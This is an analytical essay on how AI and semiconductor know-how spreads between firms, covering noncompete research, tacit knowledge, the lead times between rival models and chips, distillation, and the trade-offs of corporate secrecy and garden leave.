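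In this 2008 draft, the rate at which Michigan inventors moved fell by 19.8 percent relative to the other states. Mobility rose in those states and Michigan did not keep up, though its own rate did not fall in absolute terms. The effect was stronger for inventors in narrow technical fields. A C++ programmer with a noncompete can take a job in another industry, but a speech recognition specialist may find that every suitable employer is a competitor. Designers of AI accelerators are in a similar position to the specialist. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), also finds that noncompetes reduce mobility.

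Patent records miss people who never patent and job moves made between patents, but the study's design is still much stronger than a simple comparison of states. The effect it found is moderate. If noncompetes cut departures from OpenAI by the same fifth, its annual departure rate would fall from 18 percent to about 14 percent.

Noncompetes can protect one company's lead, but they can also hurt workers and slow the whole country's industry. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the change, and that those who switched earned less. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) finds that stricter enforcement leads companies to invest more in research but produce fewer patents, and attributes the drop in patents to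 a real loss of innovation. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) also finds less innovation, with the largest losses among the most novel patents.

### Skill that is hard to pass on

The strongest objection to the mobility argument is that much technical skill is hard to pass on. Physics Today quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send in a file, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words or symbols and perhaps nobody can. An engineer who can tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail may be unable to explain how they know.

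MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial even to nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even with the documents. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner tried to talk Edward Teller out of joining the Los Alamos laboratory, since he expected the design work to be simple. The laboratory's staff eventually grew into the thousands, and much of their work was on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

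Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The leak saved a good deal of design work, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and learn to shape it.

The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus, is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Within three years they had a design that experts considered workable. But they never had to build it, so the experiment tested only whether outsiders could work out the knowledge that can be written down.

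AI software is easier to transfer than bomb-making because the code is a complete set of instructions. Still, some of the skill needed to use it doesn't transfer with the code. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 successfully on NVIDIA's chips, but a training run reportedly failed when it tried Huawei's.

### What one departure can carry

How much an employer loses when someone leaves depends on what that person worked on. The times below are rough judgments and assume that the new employer already has competent staff:

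| | Training method | Chip kernel | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a leaver can explain from memory | The main idea, important settings and failed attempts | The order of operations and how to keep the circuits busy | A few steps in detail and the rest in outline |
| What the new employer still needs | Chips, data and its own experiments | The same kind of chip, and time to write and test the code | A factory, suitable machines and hundreds of other specialists |
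| Time before it is useful | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Years |

A training method is the easiest of these for an employee to take to another firm. The employee can explain in an hour which data to use at which stage or how to reward a model during training, and the new employer can try it on a small model the same week.

A kernel can be just as valuable, but it goes out of date sooner. FlashAttention-3, a kernel for a model's attention calculations published in July 2024, reached up to 75 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. Its predecessor, written for an older chip, had reached about 35 percent. Anyone with an equally good private kernel would have had a large advantage on the H100 until then. Part of that advantage would have disappeared anyway with the next generation of chips, which need new kernels.

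Manufacturing is different because so many steps have to go right. If a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins one chip in 1,000, about 36.8 percent of the chips survive. An engineer who makes ten of those steps perfect raises the yield to only 37.1 percent. The engineer matters much more if a single step ruins half the chips, because fixing it doubles the yield.

A senior manager who understands the whole process can bring much more. Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC researcher, joined SMIC in 2017, and SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometer chips two years later. TSMC and Samsung had introduced comparable processes in about 2015. Liang evidently helped, but SMIC already had factories and many engineers, and it could still buy most of the foreign machines it needed.

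### How long a lead lasts

The time between a company's first release and a rival's equivalent gives a rough idea of how fast capabilities spread:

| First release | Rival product | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 12 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About 4 months |
| NVIDIA's H100, 2022 | Huawei's Ascend 950DT, 2026 | About 4 years, with half the FP8 speed |

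The difference between models and chips fits the distinction between search and construction. Huawei has known the H100's published speed since 2022 and has had plenty of time to study the chip, but has lacked access to factories as good as TSMC's.

A short gap does not prove that anyone leaked a secret. DeepSeek's R1, for example, could have drawn on four kinds of source.

Technical knowledge can spread through leaks. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Q*, and in July 2024 on a related one called Strawberry. Competitors therefore had a good idea of OpenAI's direction ten months before o1 came out. Departing employees probably don't explain DeepSeek's speed, however. Fortune noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built competitive models without competing with the American companies for the same people.

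Technical knowledge also spreads through publication. Researchers had written openly for years about training models by rewarding correct answers and about giving them more computing time per question, and DeepSeek could read all of that work.

DeepSeek was also doing its own research, which it had clearly begun before it could see OpenAI's product. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Once o1 was out, DeepSeek also knew that the general approach worked, which was valuable information that OpenAI could not avoid revealing.

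Finally, a developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek showed how effective distillation can be when it used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1's help, to teach much smaller models to reason.

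The dates alone can't show how much each source contributed. DeepSeek's independent work is the best documented source, because of its earlier publications, and no public evidence suggests that DeepSeek needed a recruit from OpenAI. This weakens the case for strict controls on staff, because even if a company stopped every employee from talking, its competitors could still read published research, run experiments and query its models.

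### What companies do about it, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to tell fewer people. Suppose that each year 15 percent of those who know a method leave for a rival, and that one in ten of those leavers reveals it. If 200 people know the method, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is 95 percent. With 50 people it is 53 percent, and with ten it is 14 percent. (This assumes that people leave and talk independently of one another.)

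OpenAI seems to have followed this reasoning. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that only staff cleared for the o1 project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. But someone outside the group may then spend weeks on a problem that colleagues have already solved. Managers also have to approve access, which delays the work and shortens the lead that secrecy is meant to protect.

Access logs interfere less with research, and TSMC learned of the theft of its 2-nanometer secrets through this kind of monitoring. But logs don't capture conversations, and they help only if someone checks them. Google was slow to check the logs of Linwei Ding's uploads.

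Companies also publish less. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The embargo is longer than the four-month gap between o1-preview and R1, but a rival may well make the same discovery before it ends.

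Limits on publication can drive away the people whose knowledge they protect. Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, he reports. Other causes probably mattered. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. One former engineer complained of having to build products for Google.

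Where the law allows, an employer can pay a departing researcher not to work for a competitor for some months, a practice called garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind did this with some British staff for up to a year. If a training method stays valuable for 12 months, six months of leave removes half the benefit of poaching someone who knows it. But the company pays for work it doesn't get, and a researcher who expects to sit idle for a year may choose another employer.

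Retention pay has a mixed record, and pay is evidently only one of the things that keep researchers at a firm. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports that Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI less than two years after a $2.7 billion deal brought him back to Google. Anthropic had the best retention in SignalFire's 2025 figures, although its chief executive was unwilling to match Meta's enormous offers, according to TechRepublic.

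Society may also lose from secrecy. Semiconductor companies progressed rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s by building on each other's work, which Levin and colleagues say strong intellectual property protection might have prevented. The same may be true of AI, where competitors have learned from DeepSeek's published FP8 methods.

Outside safety researchers need some of the information that companies are most tempted to hide. They can't check a model's reasoning for signs of deception if they see only a summary of it. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind's new rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. A paper on such a weakness may help attackers for a while, but it helps competitors much less than a paper on a training method would, so the commercial case for withholding it is weak.

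Confidentiality agreements can also keep the public from learning about risks. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. American trade secret law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer. But in an open letter that June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that many AI risks don't involve breaking any law.

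California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They can remove trade secrets from the published version, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.
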